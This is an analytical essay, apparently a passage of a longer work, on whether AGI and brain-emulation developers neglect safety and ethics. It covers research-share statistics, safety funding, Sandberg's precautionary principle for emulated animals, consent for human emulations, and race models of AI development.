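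Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that their data was "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", but warned that public statements might make the neglect look worse than it was. Their claim that most AGI projects were not active on safety is well supported, because it would be false only if about half of the projects that said nothing about safety were working on it without disclosing it.

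It is less clear that this neglect should worry anyone. Drayker, a Brazilian project with one visible team member, planned to finish its first main projects between 2027 and 2030. If its founder never thought about containing a superintelligence, that added little to the danger humanity faced. The risk came mainly from projects with a real chance of success, and the survey did not measure that chance. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough substitute, but pointed out that a small, underfunded group might still succeed by luck. If that is a serious possibility, the tiny projects' silence on safety is worrying after all.

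The survey also left out most of the research that led to today's AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually and they would have dominated the results. They also left out Google Brain, which worked mostly on narrow AI. They searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple and four other large companies and found none, though Alibaba and Amazon have since trained large language models. Excluding deep learning groups was reasonable in 2020, when experts disagreed about whether deep learning could ever produce AGI. But as a result, the 72 projects poorly represent the groups that turned out to matter, apart from DeepMind and OpenAI.

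The same rules excluded people who worked on safety without building anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley are in an appendix of "other notable projects". Builders can use safety solutions that outsiders publish, so we need counts of the whole field to see how much safety work there is.

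### Safety's share of AI research

The highest recent figure comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. The share grew from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

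This count defines safety fairly narrowly, centring on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment. It classes papers about fairness, truthfulness and reliability separately. But much of what remains is only loosely connected to loss of control or human extinction. The largest topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability, or working out what happens inside a trained network. Another 298 papers are about adversarial robustness, or making systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Without these two topics, the overall share falls from 4.2% to about 2.5%. Only 34 papers in eight years were mainly about scheming and deception by AI, 9 were about control, which aims to prevent harm from an AI even if it is misaligned, and 2 were about the welfare of AI systems.

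*Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, reports a lower share from a much larger collection. ETO trained a model to find AI safety articles among English-language academic publications, and estimated that about 45,000 were published between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The number of safety articles per year grew by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew. Safety articles were cited 28 times each on average, compared with 16 for others, so they received about 3.5% of all citations to AI research.

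Newer figures from ETO imply a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* reports 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles altogether. The same calculation from ETO's figures for China gives about 1.84 million AI articles of every kind, so safety's share is about 3%. The share is higher among articles with an American author (4.5%) than among those with a Chinese author (1.5%), but safety research has grown faster than AI research in general in both countries.

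ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety because the field has no standard one, as ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains. Its definition is very broad, covering any article that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias and algorithmic fairness among the notable topics. Someone who cares only about extinction would exclude many of these articles, while someone worried about an AI that rejects loan applicants because of their sex would want to keep them.

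ETO's 3% is well below the conferences' 8.3%, even though ETO uses the broader definition. One reason is that the conferences' share rose steeply after 2023. From 2019 to 2024, the years ETO also covers, safety made up only about 1.9% of the conference papers. The other reason is that the three conferences mostly accept work on how to make machines learn, while ETO's total also includes every article that applies AI to something else. Medicine alone accounts for nearly 200,000 articles, more than three times as many as safety, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A radiologist who uses AI to look for tumours is not trying to build AGI and can hardly be accused of neglecting its dangers. The conference figure is therefore the fairer one to use against AGI developers, although most of the people at these conferences aren't trying to build AGI either.

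AGI projects didn't write most of the safety papers either. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a listed set of safety organisations and funders, which included the large AI companies. In 2019, 5 out of 9 did. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers over the whole period, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic, another leading AI company, on 51. The search missed some affiliations, probably around 10%, but researchers without links to the listed organisations and funders still produced most of the growth. Their work may well make AI safer, but it isn't evidence that the companies have become more careful.

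Counting publications may also understate how much safety work companies do. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that not all safety research is published, and that companies would say safety is built into their ordinary work. An engineer who spends a month teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes has done safety work, even if no one writes a paper about it. But outsiders can't check claims about unpublished work, and a company that says safety is part of everything it does may have nobody whose job is to think about losing control of AI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, which tried in January 2026 to measure safety's share of publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that the connection between this number and what people really want to know is dubious.

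### People and money

By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Such estimates depend on who counts as a member of the AI safety field. They probably leave out a professor who writes two papers a year on interpretability but has no connection with the field's organisations and doesn't call herself a safety researcher. Most safety papers at the big conferences now come from people without a known link to these organisations, so the number of people who do some safety research must be much larger than 600. The number who work full-time on preventing an AI catastrophe could easily be smaller than 600, because a lot of safety research is about more ordinary failures.

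Safety funding is growing even faster. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, lists 11 funders who together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total, so the field depends heavily on one donor. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing that year but expected to give $250 million in 2026. Its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so only part of this money would count under a narrow definition of safety.

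Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is more than $500 for every dollar of safety grants. Even the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 would be about 0.6% of the previous year's American investment. Private investment is also only part of global AI spending. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) notes that a similar measure leaves out companies' own research budgets, their spending on buildings and equipment, and government money.

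This comparison makes safety look worse funded than it is, because the grants leave out whatever AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. If the companies that received the $285.9 billion spent 1% of it on safety, that would be about $2.9 billion, or five times as much as all the grants of 2025. If they spent nothing, the ratio of grants to investment would be the same. The ratio therefore shows that donors provide very little compared with investors, but it doesn't show whether the companies building AI are neglecting safety.

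## Have brain emulation researchers ignored ethics?

Brain emulation researchers have written a good deal about ethics, though seldom in the documents that plan their research. Their field is too small for the kind of counting that critics apply to AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. With so few people, we can follow individual authors from one document to the next and see whether they returned to the questions they had put off.

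### What the 2008 roadmap left out

The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. Sandberg and Bostrom write that the workshop "avoided dealing with socioeconomic ramifications" as well as ethics and questions of identity. They call these subjects important, but wanted to understand the brain better first and thought future workshops would probably address them.

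Several people at the workshop could have discussed these issues, including the philosophers Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache and Nick Shackel, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about the economics of copyable brains since 1994. But the meeting lasted only two days, and it was reasonable to spend them on microscopes, computers and neurons.

The reason for waiting is harder to defend, because Sandberg and Bostrom themselves think that researchers could emulate a brain without fully understanding it. The understanding that was supposed to inform the ethics may therefore come after the first emulations, or never. Some of the ethical questions also don't depend on neuroscience, such as who owns a woman's house after she has two copies made of herself.

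Sandberg and Bostrom also give a good argument against waiting, which they use to defend studying the feasibility of such a speculative technology. They say that when the stakes may be extremely high, people should apply the best methods they have, even weak ones, since the alternative is to "turn a blind eye". This is just as good a reason to have studied the ethics of emulation with whatever philosophy was available in 2007.

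The roadmap does contain a few remarks about risk. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that researchers who emulate large mammals will investigate "safety concerns", but don't explain what these are. They mention the welfare of emulated animals once, in brackets, as something people might come to care about.

They say more about how much warning society would get. If computing power is the last obstacle, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals as computers improve, and everyone will have time to prepare for human emulations. If the last obstacle is scanning or neuroscience, powerful computers will already be available when somebody overcomes it. A fairly small project could then go quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people, before society had thought about what to do. Nobody knows which obstacle will be last, which is another reason not to leave ethics until later.

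### The 2025 report and its list of projects

Seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap left out ethics, Zanichelli and colleagues did the same. They also excluded consciousness and whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected somebody to return to such matters, but Zanichelli and colleagues say only that future editions might update the existing chapters as the science advances.

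A technical report on emulation can leave out ethics, just as a book on bridge engineering can leave out whether the town needs a bridge. However, Zanichelli and colleagues do discuss why people want to emulate brains, citing insight into memory and decision-making, quicker tests of psychiatric treatments, and AI with a brain-like architecture that might be easier to align with human values. Since they cover these benefits to society, they could also have included a page on the harms.

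A three-page summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), does a little better. It has one sentence on ethics, which says that ethical constraints around animal and human welfare "grow in complexity and relevance" as researchers move from flies to mice and people. It also has a table of projects that donors could fund, from about $100,000 to more than $10 billion, but none is about ethics. The projects include lobbying governments for science funding, studying potential market sizes, offering prizes, and emulating a mouse brain, which would cost $1 billion or more.

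The list is not presented as complete, and its compilers may have assumed that other donors would fund work on ethics. But a workshop on how to treat an emulated mouse would cost $100,000, a small addition to a $1 billion project to make one. The field has so few people that anything left out of its main planning documents may easily not get done.

### The Human Brain Project's ethics programme

The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, had a division for ethics and society that included philosophers, social scientists and specialists in public consultation. The division received a few per cent of the budget of a project that cost about €600 million.

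The programme mostly changed how the project governed itself. Each scientific division appointed a rapporteur to bring ethical problems to the ethics staff, who also tracked whether experiments on animals and people had the necessary approvals. Working groups dealt with medical data protection and dual use, meaning the use of civilian research for military or other harmful purposes. In 2018 the division published an opinion on dual use, arguing that a promise to do only civilian research is not enough because soldiers and intelligence agencies can read the published results too.

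These are real achievements, but most concern problems any large neuroscience project would have, such as handling patients' records and laboratory animals. The project initially aimed to simulate a human brain but soon moved towards building shared databases and computing tools for neuroscientists. It never came close to emulating a particular person, so its ethics staff had no practical reason to write rules about copies or consent to scanning. Their work is good evidence that brain modellers will cooperate with a well-funded ethics programme, at least when a public funder expects one.

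### Rubin's complaint about hubris

A critic alleging moral neglect might also cite Philip Rubin, a cognitive scientist who in 2012 accused some enthusiasts of "hubris" and of failing to consider things adequately. Rubin was replying to Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who had attended the 2007 workshop and who argued that people should move their minds into software, partly to keep up with AI. It appeared with Koene's chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues.

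Rubin complained that the enthusiasts underestimated how complicated brains are, and illustrated this by asking how one would emulate a chair. A person sits on it, a mouse might shelter under it from the rain, and an elephant might crush it, so a description of the chair alone leaves out much of what matters about it. Rubin thought that someone who wants to build a brain likewise needs to know what brains are for, and must consider meaning, culture, the body and its surroundings as well as neurons. Rubin did not complain in the reply about consent, suffering or danger to humanity, and was optimistic about brain science.

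Rubin's criticism has an ethical implication that he did not draw. If emulation researchers are overconfident about how well they understand the brain, their first emulations will probably lack something important. In a human emulation, that could leave the mind confused or distressed.

### Sandberg's principle

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) returns to the questions that the workshop had avoided. It surveys the ethical problems that emulation raises and discusses how they should affect policy for the field. It deals with animals first, since researchers will emulate them first.

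The moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain. An accurate emulation of a mouse would squeak and run away when something hurt it, just as the original mouse would, whether or not it felt anything. Its behaviour therefore can't settle the matter, and philosophers disagree about whether software can feel. Researchers who wait for them to agree will have no guidance when the first emulated mouse is running.

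Sandberg, as quoted by BioEdge, proposes that researchers assume an emulated animal "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it as they would the living one. In an interview carried by the news site MacSurfer, he imagines pinching a rat's tail, which is a very serious matter under the rules on animal research, and then putting on virtual reality gloves and pinching the tail of a simulated rat. Under his principle, someone who would need permission for the first pinch should also need it for the second.

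This approach is practical because laboratories already have rules for living animals and can apply them to emulations. An emulated worm or insect would require few precautions, since even strict laboratories place few restrictions on invertebrate research. An emulated mouse would require many more.

The principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it doesn't imply that emulations feel. It rests on the judgment that wasting some effort protecting software that feels nothing is a smaller mistake than possibly torturing software that does feel. If *p* is the chance that an emulation can suffer, *H* is the harm a precaution would prevent if the emulation can suffer, and *C* is the effort and lost benefit the precaution involves, then the precaution is worth taking when *pH* is greater than *C*. A virtual painkiller may take an afternoon's programming, so even a small *p* would justify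 it. Cancelling an experiment that might help thousands of patients would sacrifice much more, so whether to cancel it depends heavily on how small *p* is.

### A mouse on a hot plate

Suppose a company wants to test a new painkiller. In a standard test, researchers put a mouse on a plate heated to about 55°C and time how long it takes to lick a paw or jump. A drug that works makes the mouse slower to react. The company has an accurate emulation of a mouse and proposes to run the test in software.

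If the company follows Sandberg's principle, it will ask whether the knowledge is worth the pain, whether there is a gentler way to get it, how few mice are enough, and when the test should stop, just as it would for a living mouse. If the test would be too painful for a real mouse, the company should not run it on the emulation either. Sandberg suggested the same in a talk at TEDx Oxford, which IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises.

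The emulation also gives the company options it wouldn't have with a living mouse. Its programmers could silence the neurons that carry pain, which would be a virtual painkiller without side effects. This would be an excellent solution in most experiments, but it would ruin this one, because the company wants to know how well its drug relieves pain. As a compromise, the programmers could measure the pain signal on its way to the brain and block it before it arrives. That would show whether the drug weakens the signal, but not whether it makes pain less unpleasant once the signal has reached the brain.

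The company could also restore the mouse from a backup after each test, so that it kept no injury and no memory of the plate. This would prevent lasting harm, but if the emulation can feel, it would still have suffered during the test, just as a patient who wakes up during surgery suffers even if they later forget it.

The number of tests is a bigger problem. A company that would have used 20 living mice might run the emulation 1,000 times with slightly different doses, because software is easy to rerun. Under Sandberg's principle, each run should count as a mouse in pain, which makes the software experiment 50 times worse than the one with living mice. Someone who multiplies the harm by its probability, *p*, would expect 1,000*p* mice to suffer, which is fewer than 20 as long as *p* is below 2%. At 1%, the emulation is the kinder choice because the expected number of victims is 10, but at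 10% that number rises to 100 and the company should do fewer runs.

The example shows that the principle's main weakness is giving the possible pain of software the same weight as the certain pain of a mouse. Taken strictly, the principle removes one of the best reasons for emulating animals, since a company that moved 20 painful tests from living mice to software would get no moral credit. A defender could reply that the principle is meant to govern how researchers treat emulations they already have, and that researchers can still compare probabilities when choosing between an emulation and a living animal. That seems right, but it makes the principle more a sensible starting point for laboratory rules than a complete answer.

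Ordinary laboratories usually kill their mice when an experiment ends, but it is less clear what counts as killing an emulation. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", as when someone deletes an emulation and restores it from a backup that lacks its latest memories. Switching off the company's emulated mouse and keeping the file might be no worse than sedating a real mouse, provided someone intends to run the emulation again.

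### Could software feel pain at all?

Many people think this care is misplaced. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulated mind needn't be a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet and a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down. One can say the same of simulated pain. If this objection is correct, the company's emulation feels no more than a drawing of a mouse does. Rules to protect it would then do harm by discouraging researchers from using software in place of animals that really suffer.

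The Carboncopies Foundation answers the example of fire by saying that anyone who wants the simulated fire to be hot can add infrared lamps. Likewise, it argues, if consciousness consists of the pattern of electrical spikes that neurons produce, builders can make transistors produce the same pattern. But this reply assumes what the critic denies, that the pattern is all that matters. It also fits ordinary computers badly, because an ordinary computer running an emulation stores numbers that stand for the voltages of neurons, and doesn't send spikes around a physical network laid out like a brain. That makes it more like the simulated fire without the lamps. The reply would suit a neuromorphic chip better, if the chip's circuits fired like neurons.

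A stronger reply is that some things are still real when a computer simulates them, because all that matters about them is how their parts are organised. A program that simulates addition really adds, and two programs that simulate a game of chess really play one. So we need to know whether simulated pain would be real, like simulated addition, or not, like a simulated storm. Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by what they do, say it would be real. Others think that feeling depends on living cells or on the physical structure of the machine, in which case an emulation could reproduce a brain's behaviour perfectly and feel nothing.

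No experiment has settled this dispute, and an emulated mouse would not settle it either, since both sides expect it to behave like a real one. When Gizmodo asked Sandberg whether software can suffer, he said that it was difficult to know and that it might be best to be safe. The objection is strong enough to make *p* considerably less than one, but not so small that a laboratory can ignore painkillers that cost almost nothing.

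### Volunteers, failures and copies

Human emulation raises the question of consent, since a person, unlike a mouse, can agree to a scan. Sandberg has discussed scanning a living volunteer as a form of assisted suicide, because the scan destroys the brain and nobody can promise that the emulation will work. The first volunteers might be dying people with little to lose, but desperate people are also easily persuaded. The volunteer's consent also can't cover everything, because the emulation, not the volunteer, would have to live with the results, even though it would remember signing the form.

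Sandberg warns that early attempts to emulate a person could produce minds that have rights but whose lives are not worth living, or that can't form or express wishes. They might be in states like dementia or psychosis. Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe mental disabilities. He said they would suffer from their defects and have no representatives on any ethics committee.

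Bradley and Saad imagine how this might happen to Emma, a human emulation that a fictional company makes from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind is too disordered to have beliefs. The engineers adjust her by trial and error, and after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. She needs about another million years before she can think coherently. Later the engineers make short-lived copies of her to solve parts of problems, and repeatedly erase her memory. Bradley and Saad don't predict that emulation will go like this, but trial and error is a normal way to repair a complicated model, and if the model is a person, the errors could harm that person. They conclude that people should delay creating such systems until the ethical problems have been solved.

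Sandberg points out that operators, unlike doctors, can stop a distressed emulation and store its state, which ends the suffering without destroying the mind. They can restart it if someone later learns how to repair it. This is humane, but someone then has a long-term duty to look after the files. If the company that made the emulations goes bankrupt, a liquidator may have to decide whether to keep paying to store these damaged people.

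Copies that work well raise legal problems. A rule of one vote per person makes little sense if a candidate can make 10,000 copies of a loyal supporter before an election. When someone is copied, each copy remembers earning the same savings and marrying the same spouse. Sandberg also discusses a right to run in real time. An emulation that ran at a thousandth of normal speed would experience a four-year parliamentary term as about a day and a half, and could hardly take part in politics. Emulations would also need protection from people who might copy, alter or read their minds without permission. In his paper, Sandberg identifies these problems but leaves most of them unsolved.

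Other philosophers have built on this work. Bartlomiej Chomanski, who credits Sandberg with pioneering the subject, argued in 2022 that protecting vulnerable emulations is mostly a matter of designing good institutions, and he prefers several competing ones to a single authority. This usefully adds to a principle about how researchers should treat the animals they work with, because a scientist who refuses to run a cruel test still can't stop her employer from selling the emulation.

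### Did laboratories follow the ethicists?

The people who postponed the ethical discussion in 2007 later returned to it. Besides his 2014 paper, Sandberg wrote an article with the computer scientist Peter Eckersley on whether openness would make emulation safer (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014). Sandberg also co-chaired the Oxford meeting recorded in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). A year later he co-chaired another in Berkeley, where, according to the Foresight Institute, 60 experts discussed whether emulation and related technologies could help to align AGI.

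In a Singularity Weblog interview, *Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*, Koene also discussed legal constraints, multiple copies and who would have access to the technology. Carboncopies' *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* (2024) advertised a panel in June 2024 with Sandberg, Koene and Hanson, who had all been involved in the 2007 workshop. The topics included the moral status of digital minds, the future of work, the privacy of mental data and the risk to humanity's existence. Carboncopies' ethics department also invites the public to send in concerns.

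The 2007 workshop postponed ethics, whereas Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* gives it priority. The foundation holds that questions about identity, moral status and responsibility for an emulated mind's wellbeing "must be answered before, not after, the technology matures". It also wants builders to set up safety reviews and oversight before anyone needs them. Sandberg and Koene both did some of the postponed work after the workshop, so critics would be wrong to accuse either of ignoring ethics.

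Evidence that laboratories have used this work is harder to find. They have had a good excuse, because nobody has had an emulated mammal to protect. The plans of Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, suggest that this excuse may not last much longer.

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the brain as a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes sensory signals from the virtual body to the brain and commands from the brain to the body. But separate programs, trained to imitate flies,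 control its walking. Signals from the eyes hardly affect what the fly does, and the model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Eon admits all of this in its technical account and describes the fly as a work in progress. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* criticises the announcement as "Science by Press Release" and calls for agreed definitions and tests of success. The complaint is partly ethical. If companies describe crude models as uploaded animals, the public may worry about programs that have little in common with an animal, or may learn to ignore such claims before a more faithful emulation arrives.

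Sandberg's principle would require very little of Eon so far, because laboratories are allowed to do almost anything to a living fly. It would require more for a mouse. In its July 2025 job notice, *Animal and Tissue Preparation Technician*, Eon said it wanted "a fully emulated digital twin of a mouse within the next two years". The successful applicant would handle live mice and prepare tissue for imaging. The notice also describes Eon's mission as the "safe and scalable" development of emulation, but doesn't explain what would make it safe.

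Eon Systems has good access to ethical advice and lists Sandberg among its advisers. The director of Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and possible digital minds, introduced Andregg's presentation of the fly in San Francisco, according to Mox's *Michael Andregg presents the first digital animal*. One of the fly's makers, Philip Shiu, is also an author of the 2025 report, which thanks Sandberg for his help. These people are almost certainly aware of the ethical questions. But Eon's technical account of the fly contains no policy on when to give an emulated animal painkillers, when to stop it or what to do with its file.

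Eon is developing a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is, which could help, and plans to ask for comments on it. Carboncopies wants ethical standards for fidelity, with a minimum set of tests, partly because rich people might otherwise buy better copies of themselves than everyone else can afford. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, connect fidelity with moral status and personal agency. A good test could show that an emulated mouse is damaged before staff run it for a month, but it would not settle whether they may continue.

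Eon's public case for human emulations is about their benefits. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) says that a successful upload would be "aligned" because it would keep the person's own values, memories and relationships. Even if that is true, it does not answer Sandberg's questions about the failed attempts that might come first, or about who may copy the successful one. Those questions are slightly less urgent than the ones about the mouse emulation, which is due by the middle of 2027 on Eon's original timetable.

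## Why might builders neglect the dangers?

Most of the people accused of neglect could easily have read the warnings. Good wrote some of them, and Sandberg advises Eon Systems. There are five common explanations for why such people do so little about the danger: the least worried people may be the ones who choose to build, competition may put cautious builders at a disadvantage, professional habits may discourage speculation, money may bias judgment, and many researchers may not know the arguments. Several of these could be true at once, and each fits some kinds of neglect better than others. Nearly all the evidence concerns AI rather than brain emulation.

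### Do the least worried people become the builders?

Suppose twenty groups can build a dangerous AI, all want what is best for humanity, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth underestimates the danger and builds it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that when several altruistic agents each act on their own judgment, a project goes ahead more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

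If each of *N* groups independently misjudges a harmful project as safe with probability *p*, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For 20 groups that are each wrong 10% of the time, this chance is about 88%, so the project is likely to go ahead even though each group is usually right.

Real developers don't judge independently, however. They read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the 20 groups formed five clusters whose members always agreed, the chance that somebody starts would fall to 41%. If all 20 always agreed, it would be just 10%, but then a mistake would lead every group to go ahead and leave nobody to object. Once one group has started, others may also decide that holding back achieves nothing. This doesn't change the chance that somebody starts, but it increases the number who follow.

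A sensible group can correct for the curse. Suppose a project is as likely to be harmful as not, and each group judges correctly nine times out of ten. A group that considers the project safe should be 90% confident. If it learns that another group has independently judged the project harmful, the two judgments cancel out and its confidence should return to 50%. If two other groups have, the project is 90% likely to be harmful. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore rejects the common idea that the curse affects all agents, however they reason. In practice, though, a developer rarely knows why others have held back. They may think AGI is too dangerous or just lack the money to build it.

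The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a general principle that would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view. The same arithmetic applies to good projects that most people wrongly consider harmful. If each of 20 groups has only a 10% chance of seeing the merits of such a project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 88%. But for AI, wrongly going ahead is worse than wrongly holding back, because people can start a good project later but can't reverse an extinction.

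If builders neglect the dangers because people who worry less are more likely to become builders, they should rate the risk lower than similar people who aren't builders do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), asked AI researchers and engineers whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Selection predicts this order, but the difference between industry and academia is small, and at most 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry. Safety researchers differed much more from the other two groups. That may also be due to selection, since people who think the danger is exaggerated seldom make a career of preventing it.

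This explanation doesn't fit the heads of the leading companies well, because they aren't especially optimistic. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher gave odds of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

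Ordinary AI researchers seem to be less worried than this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The questions differ, so we can't compare the numbers exactly. But Amodei runs Anthropic even though he doesn't think the risk is small, so the people who go on to build aren't only those who think it is. Founding such a company may attract people who trust themselves to handle the danger better than their rivals would. Selection therefore explains dismissal of the risk, as with Numenta's founder, better than it explains what the largest companies do.

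### How competition can make worried builders careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

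A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 10, a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution, while differences in ability can be worth up to ten. If μ is 0.5, dropping every precaution outweighs any difference in ability.

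Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two companies have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an average payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its average payoff to about 0.54. The other company's payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut safety too.

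The two companies keep undercutting each other's safety level until both reach 0.5. Going any lower would raise the risk of disaster by more than it raised a company's chance of winning. Each company still wins half the time, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster, and each one's average payoff has fallen to 0.25. This is a race dynamic, because both companies would have been better off if neither had cut safety.

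The general formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *se* to the team, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the team's own AI, which matters only if the team wins. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, so the loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, teams choose total safety.

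More teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a small cut in safety still gives it the same advantage. Stronger enmity between teams also raises the risk, because each team values a rival's success less and will take bigger risks to prevent it.

Close capabilities are dangerous too, most obviously when everyone knows who is ahead. Suppose that *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its own level to 0.3. The second team could then win only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8. In general, the leader's safety level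 equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas for three states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

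The race to build AI is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Teams that know they are weak see that they need to take risks to win, and leaders that know a rival is close behind have reason to take risks too.

Adding teams can sometimes make a disaster less likely. If ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, two teams cause a disaster about 2% of the time, and five teams about 0.5% of the time.

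The model is very simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other and that all precautions slow a team down. But some safety work improves the product, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, and competition gives a company no reason to cut that work. Developers also have to decide when to launch, which the model leaves out.

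*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the AGI race as a problem of pre-emption, in which rivals try to move first even though they would share any catastrophe. Some invented numbers show why the shared danger may not deter them. Suppose that launching an AI today has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and that a company values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0.4. If the rival will certainly launch today unless the company does, launching is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to the company and holding back is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the chance of disaster were 90%, the values would be 0.1 and 0.04, and the company would still launch, because the danger reduces both values in the same proportion.

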